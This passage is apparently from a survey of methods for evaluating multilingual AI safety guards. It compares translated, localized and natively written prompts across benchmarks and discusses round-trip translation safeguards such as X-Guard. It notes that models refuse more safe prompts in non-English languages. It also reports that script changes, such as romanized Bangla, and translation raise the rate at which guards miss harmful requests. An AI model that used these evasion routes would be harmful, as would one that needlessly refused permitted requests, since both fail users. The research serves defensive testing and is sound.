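In a second experiment, Somers compared three easy texts (a children's story, weather bulletins and a tourist phrasebook) with three of the harder ones. The forward translations of the easy texts scored better, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. So a high round-trip score did not show that a text was easy to translate either.

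Somers relied on automatic scores and wanted people to judge intelligibility before considering the question settled. The 2005 web translators also made cruder errors than current systems do. Oksanen reviews later work, including a 2020 study in which Moon and colleagues used measures that compare meaning instead of matching words. They found that round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but still only weakly with ratings of single sentences. A tester checking whether a particular prompt kept its meaning has to rely on the weaker, sentence-level result.

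Interest in round-trip evaluation has continued partly because small languages have few alternatives. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that many automatic evaluation methods have to be trained on existing translations, which are scarce in low-resource settings. Frontull and Moser cite the paper to support using round trips to evaluate translation into and out of Ladin.

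#### The advantage of using one system twice

Somers always used the same translator in both directions, so that experiment could not show how much the pairing mattered. Frontull and Moser tried every pairing of their three models, so their scores can be used for a simple estimate of this effect. Three of the pairings use one model in both directions, and six use two different models. Within each group, every model is used equally often in each direction, so differences in the models' general ability cancel out when the group averages are compared.

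When Italian sentences were translated into Ladin and back, pairings that used the same model in both directions averaged 66.1 BLEU and pairings of different models averaged 57.7, a difference of 8.4 points. For sentences that started in Ladin, the averages were 74.3 and 64.1. This is among the most direct published measurements of same-system dependence, but it covers only one language pair.

Testers usually cannot change the safeguard's translator, only the system that produces the test. In the results from Italian, the other two models scored higher on Ladin written by the model from the rule-based line than on Ladin they had written themselves, which the average does not show. Switching to a different forward translator may therefore make the test easier by accident.

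Oksanen's fine-tuned back-translator, which hid many of the planted errors, also reproduced much of its training text. With fine-tuning, the share of back-translations that copied the official English version word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%. On text unlike anything in the training manuals, the share that an automatic judge rated as having the same meaning as the official English fell from 80.5% to 67.8%.

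The two test manuals repeated much of their text from older manuals, and 69% of the text units in one and 42% in the other appeared word for word in the training data. Safety tests could overlap with training data in a similar way, since many reuse English prompts from a few public collections. If a back-translator is fine-tuned on those collections, part of its score will probably come from recall of the English prompts.

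### Classifiers and translated text

Translation quality is only an indirect guide to whether a guard makes the right decision. Artetxe and colleagues studied classifiers' decisions directly, using natural language inference. In this task, a classifier labels the second sentence (the hypothesis) as following from the first (the premise), contradicting it or doing neither.

They mainly used XNLI, a benchmark in 15 languages. Its makers collected the sentence pairs in English, then had professional translators translate each premise and hypothesis separately into the other languages. Suppose both English sentences contain "begin", and it is translated with a different verb in each. After machine translation back into English, the premise may contain "start" and the hypothesis "commence". The meaning is the same, but the two sentences now have fewer words in common.

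The models tended to take a shortcut, answering that a hypothesis follows from its premise when it repeats many of the premise's words. That is the correct answer for exactly one third of the pairs in XNLI. A multilingual model trained on original English gave it for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the pairs in the other languages.

Training on round-trip English teaches the model to rely less on shared words, because the two sentences of each training pair are also translated separately. With Finnish as the intermediate language, this training raised the score on test items machine-translated into English from 77.7% to 82.3%.

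Much of this gain had little to do with understanding the sentences better. When Artetxe and colleagues kept the original classifier and adjusted only how readily it gave each of the three answers, accuracy rose to 80.6%, which is 2.9 of the 4.6 points. The adjustment used the test items' own distribution of answers, so this figure is optimistic. The result still suggests that a guard's threshold set on ordinary English may be too high or too low for machine-translated English. AUC and AUPRC may not reveal this problem because they do not depend on any one threshold.

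Training on round-trip text also made some errors more common. On a separate English test, accuracy on pairs with misleading word overlap rose from 64.9% to 80.6%, but accuracy on pairs that depend on opposites (such as "hot" and "cold") fell from 72.9% to 56.6%. If a guard reacted the same way, it might become worse at telling a request to prevent harm from a request to cause it. The numbers may differ for guards, but a developer who trains on round-trip English could check for this problem with pairs of prompts that are identical except for one word, which is replaced by its opposite.

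#### Gains that disappear on native text

The experiment most relevant to safety compares how models trained on translated data perform on translated and native tests. Existing non-English benchmarks were translations, so Artetxe and colleagues built a new one in Spanish. They took premises from Spanish websites and asked native speakers to write the hypotheses, which produced 2,490 examples. They trained a multilingual model on several versions of the same English data and tested it in Spanish.

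| Training text | Accuracy on Spanish translated by people | Accuracy on native Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| English after a round trip through Spanish | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| English after a round trip through Finnish | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 87.1% | 81.1% |

The two columns use different sentences, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the gains within each column can. Training on machine-translated Spanish added 2.0 points on the translated test and 0.3 on the native one, which is about the size of the variation between repeated training runs. Someone who had only the translated test would have concluded that the translated training data helped, though the improvement barely appeared on native Spanish.

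Training on machine-translated Finnish worked almost as well as training on machine-translated Spanish, even when the test was in Spanish. The model evidently benefited more from training on translated text of any kind than from training in the test language. Guards such as PolyGuard and CREST could score higher on translated tests for the same reason.

Professionals produced the test translations in the middle column and a machine produced the training translations, but the adaptation still carried over. Having people translate a safety test, as in MultiJail, therefore does not by itself prevent this kind of overstatement.

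#### A translated test that was too hard

The error ran in the opposite direction for the method closest to a pivot safeguard, which looked worse on the translated test than it was. Before Artetxe and colleagues' work, the best published system that translated XNLI into English before classifying it trailed the best system overall by 4.6 points. They cut the gap to 0.8 by adapting the classifier to translated text and adjusting the balance of its answers. They argue that two rounds of translation reduce this method's performance, the first by people out of English and the second by a machine back into it.

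Artetxe returned to the subject with other colleagues in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023). According to *Gold vs. Translation*, their adapted version of the method reduces the problems of translated benchmarks but does not remove them.

Results for question answering, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, show how much the effect depends on the way people produced the test. On the MLQA benchmark, round-trip training raised the average score only from 61.8 to 62.4 when the tester translated everything into English, and it brought no clear gain when the model read the original languages. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the small effect to the translators, who saw the sentence with the answer while they translated the question and could use matching words.

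If a tester translates a user's prompt and a chatbot's response separately, the same drug or weapon may have one name in the prompt and another in the response. This mismatch could affect guards that judge the two together, but it does not affect filters that judge a single prompt. Translating each exchange as a single document would reduce the risk.

### Recent work on translated exams

Most of these experiments used systems that newer language models have overtaken, so the effects may not persist. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, looked for them in English exam questions translated into Chinese. Many researchers suspect that translated questions keep traces of English that help a model find the answer. These traces would raise its score, while mistranslation would lower it. Lin and colleagues define the difference between the model's scores on the translated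 questions and on a natural Chinese version of them as the sum of these two effects. Like h(*x*), the natural version does not exist, so they used several substitutes.

One substitute was a round-trip test, in which three OpenAI models answered questions from the exam collection MMLU and the reading test Belebele in the original English and after translation from Chinese back into English. Accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on the original English (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). Excluding the model whose answers most often failed to parse reduced the difference to 1.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

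Lin and colleagues treat this figure as a noisy upper bound on the help that English traces give. For pivot safeguards, it shows more directly that a round trip through Chinese lowered these models' scores by about two points. The true drop was probably somewhat larger, because the study discarded back-translations that overlapped too little with the English, about 7% of the exam questions and 13% of the reading items. In two of the discarded cases, the Chinese item was a completely different question from the English one because of an error in the published test.

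#### Translated against native questions

The second comparison set translated MMLU questions against 545 questions from Chinese regional exams.

| Model | Translated questions | Native questions | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% | +0.2 (−6.4 to +6.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 64.5% | +2.9 (−4.3 to +10.1) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.3% | 79.1% | +1.2 (−5.7 to +7.6) |
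| DeepSeek-chat | 76.7% | 84.5% | −7.8 (−14.3 to −1.5) |
| Qwen-max | 72.7% | 85.1% | −12.5 (−19.0 to −5.9) |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% | +4.0 (−3.7 to +11.5) |

If translation inflated scores in general, the differences would be positive. The only two differences clearly distinguishable from zero are negative, and both belong to models from Chinese companies. Those models may handle natural Chinese better than translated Chinese, or they may be stronger on the material that Chinese exams cover. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the questions also differ.

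The intervals also allow for an effect large enough to matter in practice, such as inflation of six points for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues found no general inflation, but 228 translated questions were too few to rule out a moderate amount.

#### The same questions in more natural Chinese

The last experiment comes closest to comparing F(*x*) with h(*x*). Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content, and kept 119 of the rewritten questions. Across five models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +7.1. Two people then checked 50 of the rewrites, and on the 46 that both accepted, the average gain was 0.9 points. The translated wording did not appear to inflate the scores and, if anything, lowered them slightly.

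Lin and colleagues put more weight on the difference between two types of question. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on questions they had classed as strongly marked by translation and fell by 1.5 points on weakly marked ones. But they had classed the questions by the OpenAI models' earlier answers, not by their wording. A question counted as strongly marked if all three models had answered it correctly in English and at least one had failed in Chinese, and as weakly marked if all three had answered correctly in both languages.

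Such a selection can produce the result on its own. Almost any new wording gives a model a chance to improve on a question it got wrong, but it can't improve on one it got right. Random rewording that made the questions no more natural would probably show some of the same pattern. To rule this out, speakers would have to rate how natural each question sounds before any model answers it. The rewrites also came from a machine, so their Chinese may contain some translationese of its own.

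#### Predicting native results

*Gold vs. Translation* examined whether scores on translated questions predict scores on native ones. It tested 29 language models on MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and compared the results with the models' scores on seven test sets that originated in those languages.

Agreement on how the models ranked varied widely. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.89 for Swedish university entrance and licensing exams, and the five best models were the same on both tests. For a set of questions about Swedish people and events, it was 0.51.

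Strong models do well on most tests, so some agreement between translated and native test scores is inevitable. *Gold vs. Translation* therefore used a regression to check whether the translated score added information beyond a model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. It clearly did for four of the seven native tests. Two results were too unstable to rely on, and the translated score added nothing significant for the questions about Sweden.

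Local content alone does not explain the pattern, since a Norwegian quiz with many questions about the country's culture was among the four clear successes. The questions about Sweden were also the only ones without answer options, so their format may have contributed to the poor result. The most likely explanation is that translated tests predict native results well when both cover similar material. If the same holds for safety, a translated set of questions about making explosives might predict a guard's relative performance on native requests on the same topic, but it would be a weaker guide to how the guard handles local slurs or political threats.

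A translated test can rank safeguards correctly and still inflate their scores. If it added six points to every safeguard's recall, a company would still pick the best one but would underestimate how many harmful prompts it misses. *Gold vs. Translation* measures whether translated tests preserve rankings and leaves open whether their scores are accurate.

Another reason for caution is that scores on translated benchmarks match local people's judgments less closely than scores on benchmarks built in the language. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks by Wu and colleagues (2025), which found correlations with those judgments of 0.47 for translated benchmarks and 0.68 for benchmarks built in the language.

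### Applying the results to safety filters

The shared-translation effect depends on how much more often translation preserves the meaning of translated prompts than of prompts in speakers' own wording, and on how much better the guard performs when the meaning is preserved. The first difference was probably positive for human-translated news in the translation competition, since systems translated such text into English better than they translated original text.

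The size of the effect is hard to extrapolate to chatbot prompts for two reasons. News is in standard written language whether or not it is translated, so the competition's results could not reflect the loss of slang, dialect and misspellings in a translated safety test. That loss would make the effect larger for chat. However, machines make more translation errors than professional translators, particularly in low-resource languages, and machine-translated prompts may be garbled often enough to reverse the direction of the effect.

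Exam results are also an uncertain guide to the second factor. Four answer options can help a model work out what a clumsily translated question means, and a guard has no such help. But a guard may need to understand less of the meaning, because a mention of a bomb can trigger it even in broken English. It might then also flag a harmless question that mentions a bomb. The net effect depends on the guard and its threshold.

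Harmful prompts pose two problems that news and exam questions don't. Some people word them to avoid a filter, and a safety-trained translator may refuse to translate them. Both problems affect prompts written by speakers of a language as well as prompts translated into it, though not necessarily to the same degree. Only tests that run guards on both kinds of prompt can measure the difference.

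## Safety benchmarks that compare translated, localized and natively written prompts

A pivot safeguard could do worse on natively written prompts because its translator handles them badly, or because those prompts are harder for any model. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 help separate these explanations, since most of the guards and chatbots they cover read prompts without translating them. But few of these benchmarks contain much text without an English source. Several prompt sets that their makers call native, localized or culturally grounded went through machine translation.

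### Three kinds of prompt for Southeast Asia

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards and general language models in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Each item has an English version, so it is possible to measure how much worse a model performs when the same request is in another language. The benchmark has three subsets.

The general subset contains post-edited translations of 600 items from three English safety datasets. Google Translate produced the first version, and bilingual speakers then had to edit every item without changing its meaning, though they could make the wording ruder or more natural. In a preliminary trial, annotators who started from Google's version produced almost identical texts, which suggests that the machine's wording still shaped the result.

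For the "in-the-wild" subset, speakers listed 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, public figures and taboos. They wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one safe and one harmful, in both English and their own language. These prompts are the closest the benchmark comes to native writing. But a writer who has to supply each prompt in both languages may write the English first and translate it, so some of these prompts may contain translationese too.

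The third subset consists of requests for content about things people should not do in a particular country. A language model inserted these into three English templates, and professional translators translated the results, so the subjects are local but the wording comes from English.

The table shows AUPRC averaged over the 24 models in the published results, with the share of prompts that count as harmful.

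| Subset | English | Southeast Asian languages | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (post-edited translation) | 87.9 | 82.5 | 58% |
| In-the-wild (written by speakers) | 94.5 | 88.4 | 50% |
| Content generation (templates, translated by people) | 51.7 | 46.1 | 22% |

Tasawong and colleagues report average losses from English to the other languages of 5.7, 6.1 and 5.4 points, within 0.3 points of the losses calculated from these averages. If speakers' own wording were much harder for models than post-edited translation, the loss should be clearly largest on the in-the-wild prompts, but it is only 0.4 points larger there than on the general subset.

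The near-equality of these losses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the in-the-wild scores start close to the maximum. Their distance from a perfect score more than doubles, from 5.5 to 11.6 points, while on the general subset it grows by less than half, from 12.1 to 17.5. Native wording may therefore reduce scores more than the raw losses suggest. The comparison also provides little evidence about pivot safeguards, whose translators could have trouble with wording that a multilingual model handles easily.

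The prompts that speakers wrote were the easiest of the three subsets in every language group. Their English versions were also the easiest, so local wording cannot explain the result. A more likely reason is that the writers had to produce one clearly safe and one clearly harmful prompt on each subject. Local names and places evidently did little to confuse the models when the intent was clear.

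#### How much harder the cultural requests are

The content-generation requests scored about 36 points below the general subset, in English as well as in the other languages. Changing the language lowers scores by only about six points, so content can matter far more than language. A company that translated its English tests perfectly would still miss this kind of failure, and perfect back-translation would not fix it.

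However, part of the 36 points arises because AUPRC depends on the share of harmful prompts, which is 58% in the general subset and only 22% here. For example, a guard that catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones has a precision of 85% when 58% of prompts are harmful, but only 53% when 22% are.

By a rough calculation, the change in the mix of prompts could account for about 23 points of the 36-point drop. If a guard's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUPRC of 88 when 58% of the prompts are harmful would fall to about 65 when 22% are. The remaining 13 points would still be about twice the loss from changing the language.

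Two choices in building the subset also made it harder. Tasawong and colleagues kept only requests that a language model had not refused, which removed many of those easiest for a model to recognize as harmful. Their annotators could also label a prompt "sensitive", and did so for 52% of them. The scoring treats these prompts as safe, so flagging one counts as a false alarm. The Burmese results are especially uncertain because only eight of the 215 requests count as harmful.

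Tasawong and colleagues provide better evidence that local knowledge matters. They told three language models to consider the norms of the country concerned. The score of a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text rose by 7.3 points in the regional languages and 3.5 in English. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which lack that specialized training, fell by 1.5 and 2.7 points in the regional languages. The English gain shows that some of the first model's knowledge of these countries helped even when there was no foreign-language text to read.

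### Local names in translated prompts

Changing only part of a prompt is a more controlled way to study local content. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) did this in *How I Aligned Your Model* for MSafeTemp, a collection whose evaluation set covers 60 languages. A language model replaced the phrase that made an English prompt harmful with a labelled blank and translated the rest. It then filled the blank with either a generic harmful term or, where one fitted, a local group, institution or event. Both versions keep the same sentence frame, although the model could adjust the wording around a local name.

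The prompts come from two English datasets, HarmBench (200 direct requests) and WildGuardMix (500 held-out prompts, many with more elaborate adversarial framing). The table gives the attack success rate for six of the eight models in the main results. The other two, GPT-OSS-20B and a newer version of Apertus-8B, gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the prompts in every column.

| Model | HarmBench: English | Translated | Localized | WildGuardMix: English | Translated | Localized |
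|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 9.3% |

Translation alone had no consistent effect. Olmo answered none of the original HarmBench requests harmfully but 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama did better after translation. In a paired comparison across languages, localizing the translated prompts lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. Apertus-8B and Olmo were the exceptions. The paired comparison is more reliable than the table's averages because only some templates had a suitable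 local name.

This shows that local content doesn't always make a safety test harder. Naming a specific group or event may make the danger easier to recognize than a generic term does. Neuwinger and colleagues note that a local name can make a prompt more severe than the English original from which it inherits its label.

They still defend localization because the two versions exposed different failures. When the rest of the wording stayed fixed, local and generic terms caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the behaviors that failed with at least one kind of term failed with both. Of the failures specific to one version, about 45% occurred only with local names and about 55% only with generic terms.

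Some of this would probably happen with any change of term. Templates that failed with only some of their terms produced at least 60% of all unsafe answers, and testing one term per template missed about half of the templates that could fail. So a second generic term might also have exposed new failures. To show that local names have an effect of their own, a tester would have to compare them with an equal number of additional generic terms.

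Native or fluent speakers rated the prompts as natural (4.43 out of 5) and culturally fitting (4.46). They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. The raters covered only 11 of the 60 languages, with one or two people per language, so the high averages are weak evidence about most of the collection. A more basic limit is that Gemma-4-31B wrote and translated the prompts, and other models checked them. Prompts written by a model may lack the slang and odd phrasing of real messages. Gemma was also one of the models tested.

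#### A contrary result from African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested localized prompts in seven African languages. Native speakers adapted 100 harmful English prompts to African settings, and the benchmark compared these with direct translations of the originals. Models refused the adapted prompts least often. However, the speakers changed much more than one phrase, and Akinode and colleagues caution that the adapted prompts are usually richer than the originals and not equivalent to them. The lower refusal rate may therefore reflect more complicated requests as well as the local settings.

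The benchmark also has 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English about local politics, conflicts and social harms. To make this set difficult, the collectors kept only prompts that GPT-5.2 did not easily refuse. All the text in African languages began as machine translation, which speakers then corrected. The benchmark can therefore show how models handle African subjects, but not how they handle requests first written in Hausa or Amharic.

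Akinode and colleagues also show that refusals can fall without a rise in harmful help. They added a third category, deflection, for answers that neither refuse nor help, usually because the model did not understand the request. GPT-3.5's refusals fell from 56.3% in English to 17.8% in the African languages, while its deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1% and its attack success rate hardly changed (39.9% and 38.1%). Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate more than doubled, from 13.9% to 32.6%. A test that recorded only refusals could not distinguish the two models' problems.

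### African benchmarks and what they mean by "native"

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) is often cited for the claim that English tests overstate safety elsewhere. It started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. The experts, who included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, knew which kinds of misinformation or prejudice were common locally. Their questions are a much better source of African content than a translated American dataset.

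More steps separate those questions from the test than the description "culturally grounded" suggests. Abdullahi and colleagues selected questions in English. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules of conduct for each, and two other language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke the rules. Google Translate then translated both the rules and the conversations into African languages, so the guards were never tested on the experts' own wording in an African language.

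Human review was limited to one volunteer in each of four languages (Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba), who reviewed 20 pairs of rules and conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues used these reviews to choose a cutoff on an automatic measure of translation quality, then applied that cutoff to the other languages. The filter removed all the Tumbuka items and reduced the Igbo test set from 388 items to 98. The remaining items are those whose translations scored highest on the automatic measure.

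The benchmark compares three conditions. In the first, the rules and conversations are both in English. In the second, only the conversations are in an African language. In the third, which the paper calls "full localization", both are. For the large model DeepSeek-3.1, F1 fell from 98.4% to 83.1% and then 80.6%. CultureGuard, a multilingual guard, scored 86.8%, 69.9% and 67.0%. Of the 15 models, only PolyGuard scored higher in the third condition than in English, and its English score was just 58.3%.

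These results support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that English-centric benchmarks "overestimate real-world multilingual safety". The African subject matter is present in all three conditions, including English, where several models scored above 98%, so the drop comes from the change of language and any translation errors, not from the experts' local knowledge. Testing whether existing benchmarks overestimate protection in real use would also require scoring the same guards on conversations that speakers of those languages wrote.

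In the third condition, Abdullahi and colleagues translated the rules as well as the conversations, and the F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard-120B fell from 81.5% to 52.0%. Many developers could avoid this added difficulty by keeping their rules in English, whatever language their customers write in. The second condition is therefore often the better guide to the drop in performance that users would face.

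*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one open-weight model with machine-translated prompts and counted 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five languages, compared with none to 75 prompts in English. It advises treating the non-English figures as a lower bound on the problem because UbuntuGuard found sharp drops for "fully localized" prompts. But UbuntuGuard's prompts were also machine-translated. Natively written prompts may well produce more unsafe answers than machine-translated ones, but comparing English prompts with machine-translated ones cannot show this.

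#### Which version came first

The labels in a newer benchmark, *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), make it easy to mistake translated prompts for natively written ones. It compares scores on what its figures call "native African languages" with scores on "English translations", but the English came first. The language model Grok 3 wrote scenarios for each country and then safe and unsafe prompts, all in English. People from each country assessed the scenarios and labelled the prompts. Google's translation service then translated the prompts into ten African languages, and speakers of those languages corrected the translations.

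By the definitions used here, the African-language items are post-edited translations. They are better than raw machine output because speakers were involved at several stages, and particularly because reviewers looked for unnatural phrasing and changes of intent, but they are still not a sample of what speakers would write. A reader who took the word "native" at face value would use the benchmark as evidence about natively written prompts, which it does not contain.

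The reversed labels could cause a second error, in estimating how much a pivot safeguard would gain from translation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points higher in English, but the English prompts were Grok's originals and had never passed through a translator. A developer who took them for translations of native prompts might expect a good translator to recover most of that difference. The actual gain from translating African-language messages could be much smaller.

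Azime and colleagues had sound practical reasons for having a model write the text, though these reasons do not change what the text can measure. Inventing harmful prompts requires people to spend long periods thinking about abuse, self-harm or violence, and generating the text first reduced that exposure. Grok also produced scenarios on sensitive topics that some other models had refused to write.

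### Forum posts, Latin letters and mixed languages

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 items in 12 languages. Some are translations of English prompts, some are translations adapted to local customs and laws, and some are native texts from forums, social media and other online sources. This mixture should allow a direct comparison, but the main results break scores down by language and type of harm, not by the origin of the text, so they cannot show whether the native items were harder for models.

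Even with those scores, comparing items by origin would require care. Ning and colleagues used two guard models, one of them Llama Guard 3, to select harmful posts from their collection. Harmful posts that both guards missed were likely to drop out, so the remaining native items may be unusually easy for similar guards. A model may also treat a forum post differently from a chatbot request, since someone insulting an ethnic group online, for example, is not asking for help with anything.

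Their check of translation quality is more directly useful. In Bengali and Malay samples, plain translation by a language model had error rates of 71% and 36%. The rates fell to 12% and 3% after the model assessed and revised its work and people reviewed it. Not every error changes whether a prompt is harmful, and the samples included cultural adaptation as well as literal meaning. Still, a test using the first Bengali version would have contained more faulty prompts than sound ones by this standard.

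Ning and colleagues justify collecting native material partly by citing Jain and colleagues (2024), who found that models produced more toxic output when prompted with naturally occurring toxic text than with translated text. Because that study measured how models continue a text, not whether a guard catches a request, it gives a reason to expect a difference for safeguards but not an estimate of its size.

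#### The same request in different letters

Many Bangla speakers type their language in Latin letters or mix it with English, Hindi or Urdu, and machine-translated tests normally omit these forms. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these forms using three versions of each of 2,049 test prompts. The request and label stay the same across versions, so differences in content don't affect the comparison. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each system wrongly labelled safe.

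| System | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Mixing languages made little difference, but writing prompts in Latin letters nearly doubled the number that PolyGuard missed and more than doubled the number missed by IndicGuard, a guard for Indian languages. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer prompts in Latin letters, though it had missed more than half in Bangla script. For PolyGuard and IndicGuard, a test in Bangla script would greatly overstate how well they protect people who type in Latin letters. Romanized text does not always make attacks more successful, however. Kabir and colleagues also cite a study of Indian languages that found fewer successful attacks with romanized or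 mixed text when models had to answer in a fixed format.

The altered prompts are artificial. A language model changed the script, and a program replaced some Bangla words with aligned words from a machine translation, without following the grammar of natural mixed speech. Real users also spell the same Bangla word in several ways. The experiment may therefore understate how hard such messages are, and the small effect of mixing languages needs to be confirmed with text that speakers wrote.

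Not all the Bangla originals were natively written, either. At least 43% of the unsafe test prompts came from XSafety and MultiJail, which consist of translations, and another 44% came from LinguaSafe, which has mixed sources. The results clearly show that the written form of the same prompt matters, but they don't measure how often guards miss requests originally written in Bangla.

Kabir and colleagues also trained a small guard model on all three forms. It missed only 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 0.4% in Latin letters. Its training and test prompts came from the same six sources, and the same model romanized both sets, so its score depends on a process shared between training and testing, much as a pivot safeguard's score can depend on shared translation. A fair test of the romanized result would use messages that Bangla speakers had spelled in Latin letters themselves.

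### The case for native writing, and its costs

The strongest reason to have speakers write the prompts is that translation cannot add a harm that the English source lacks. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives this reason for its design, which sets out 25 kinds of harm for each country based on local institutions, platforms and laws. The vocabulary of the Southeast Asian benchmark also supports the argument. Even in the English versions, 48% of the different words in the speakers' prompts do not occur in the general subset, and many of these are names of places, foods and festivals.

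Some makers of translated benchmarks accept part of this argument. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated two English datasets into five Indian languages and found that attack success rates rose sharply, especially for structured adversarial prompts. They call translated benchmarks necessary but not sufficient. This position seems right for a developer with no other data, because a guard that fails on simple translated threats has a serious problem however it performs on native ones.

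Translated sets also have the advantage of containing the same requests in every language, which native sets usually don't. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used the same items in English and 11 other languages. One of the two small models it tested refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Because the items were matched, this difference can't be due to speakers of some languages writing harmless questions that look more suspicious, though translation errors could still explain it.

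Separate native sets lack this control, so a difference in scores may come from the topics, the languages or the writers' ideas of what counts as harmful. Pairing each native prompt with an English version, as Tasawong and colleagues did, allows a comparison between languages, but not between a speaker's wording and a machine translation of the same request. Once the pairs exist, a tester could add that comparison with little extra work by machine-translating the English half of each pair into the speaker's language and scoring it beside the speaker's own version.

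Disagreement about labels is harder to remove, because it can reflect real differences within a country. The annotators in Southeast Asia disagreed more about cultural requests than about general ones. For example, they were split on whether criticism of the Thai royal family is safe. Writing prompts in the local language does not resolve disagreement about what a guard should do with them, and a majority vote can hide that many speakers would object to either decision. A developer can report contested prompts separately, which at least keeps them from changing the score on clear threats.

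Benchmark developers still use machine translation mainly because of cost. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 students at 18 dollars an hour but could not find qualified annotators for Brunei, Cambodia, East Timor or Laos. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that recruiting speakers for sensitive work is too slow to keep up with model releases, and that such projects rarely cover small languages at scale. The shortage of speakers is worst for low-resource languages. A tester with a small budget can use translated prompts for broad coverage and pay speakers for a few hundred requests in each of the languages with the most users or the weakest translation.

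## Guards built from machine translation, scored on translated and on native prompts

X-Guard is a pivot safeguard whose translator was trained on machine-translated text, and its makers also tested it on machine-translated text. Tasawong and colleagues later included it in their Southeast Asian benchmark, which has both post-edited translations and prompts written by speakers of the languages. X-Guard's results on a circular test can therefore be compared with its results on an outside one, although an important detail of the outside test's set-up is unclear.

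### What X-Guard's translator learned

Upadhayay and Behzadan began with about 39,000 English responses, most of them produced by a version of Meta's Llama model that no longer refuses harmful requests. They used Google Cloud Translation to translate the responses into 132 languages, producing about five million text pairs. They then fine-tuned mBART-50, a model that could already translate 49 languages into English, to recover the original English from Google's translations. A separate three-billion-parameter guard model, based on the language model Qwen 2.5, judges the English output.

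All the Thai in the fine-tuning data was Google's machine translation. X-Guard is therefore an example of a back-translator that learned to reverse a forward system's translations of harmful text. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that Google's translationese carried over into X-Guard and limits how well it handles slang and culturally specific harm.

The translator's training data also included answers to harmful requests, while a safeguard mostly has to translate the requests themselves. In one published example, the translator turned a Maithili question about attacking a local government office into a garbled English statement that mentioned the Gaza Strip and affirmed that such damage was possible. The statement resembled the answers in the training data. The guard model flagged it, and Upadhayay and Behzadan present this as a case where X-Guard detected the intent despite a poor translation.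 But that result depended on the garbled English still containing something harmful.

Fine-tuning clearly improved the translator's scores. The edit rate in the table is the number of word changes needed to make the translation match the reference text, per 100 reference words, so lower is better.

| Measure | Languages mBART-50 already knew | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU before fine-tuning | 22.6 | 3.6 |
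| BLEU after fine-tuning | 39.7 | 19.1 |
| Edit rate before | 416 | 1,206 |
| Edit rate after | 373 | 343 |

If Google also produced the text for this evaluation, part of the gain comes from practice at reversing Google's translations. Some of the output also remained poor, with average edit rates above 300. A rate can exceed 100 only when a translation is longer than its reference, so these averages suggest that the translator sometimes kept generating words far past the end of the text.

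The gains were uneven. For example, BLEU fell by 8.2 points for Latvian and 3.2 for Spanish. These single-language figures are rough because the reference for each language seems to be only about 150 words long. A reference of that length would explain why every published change in edit rate is a multiple of two thirds of a point.

### A low score on a circular test

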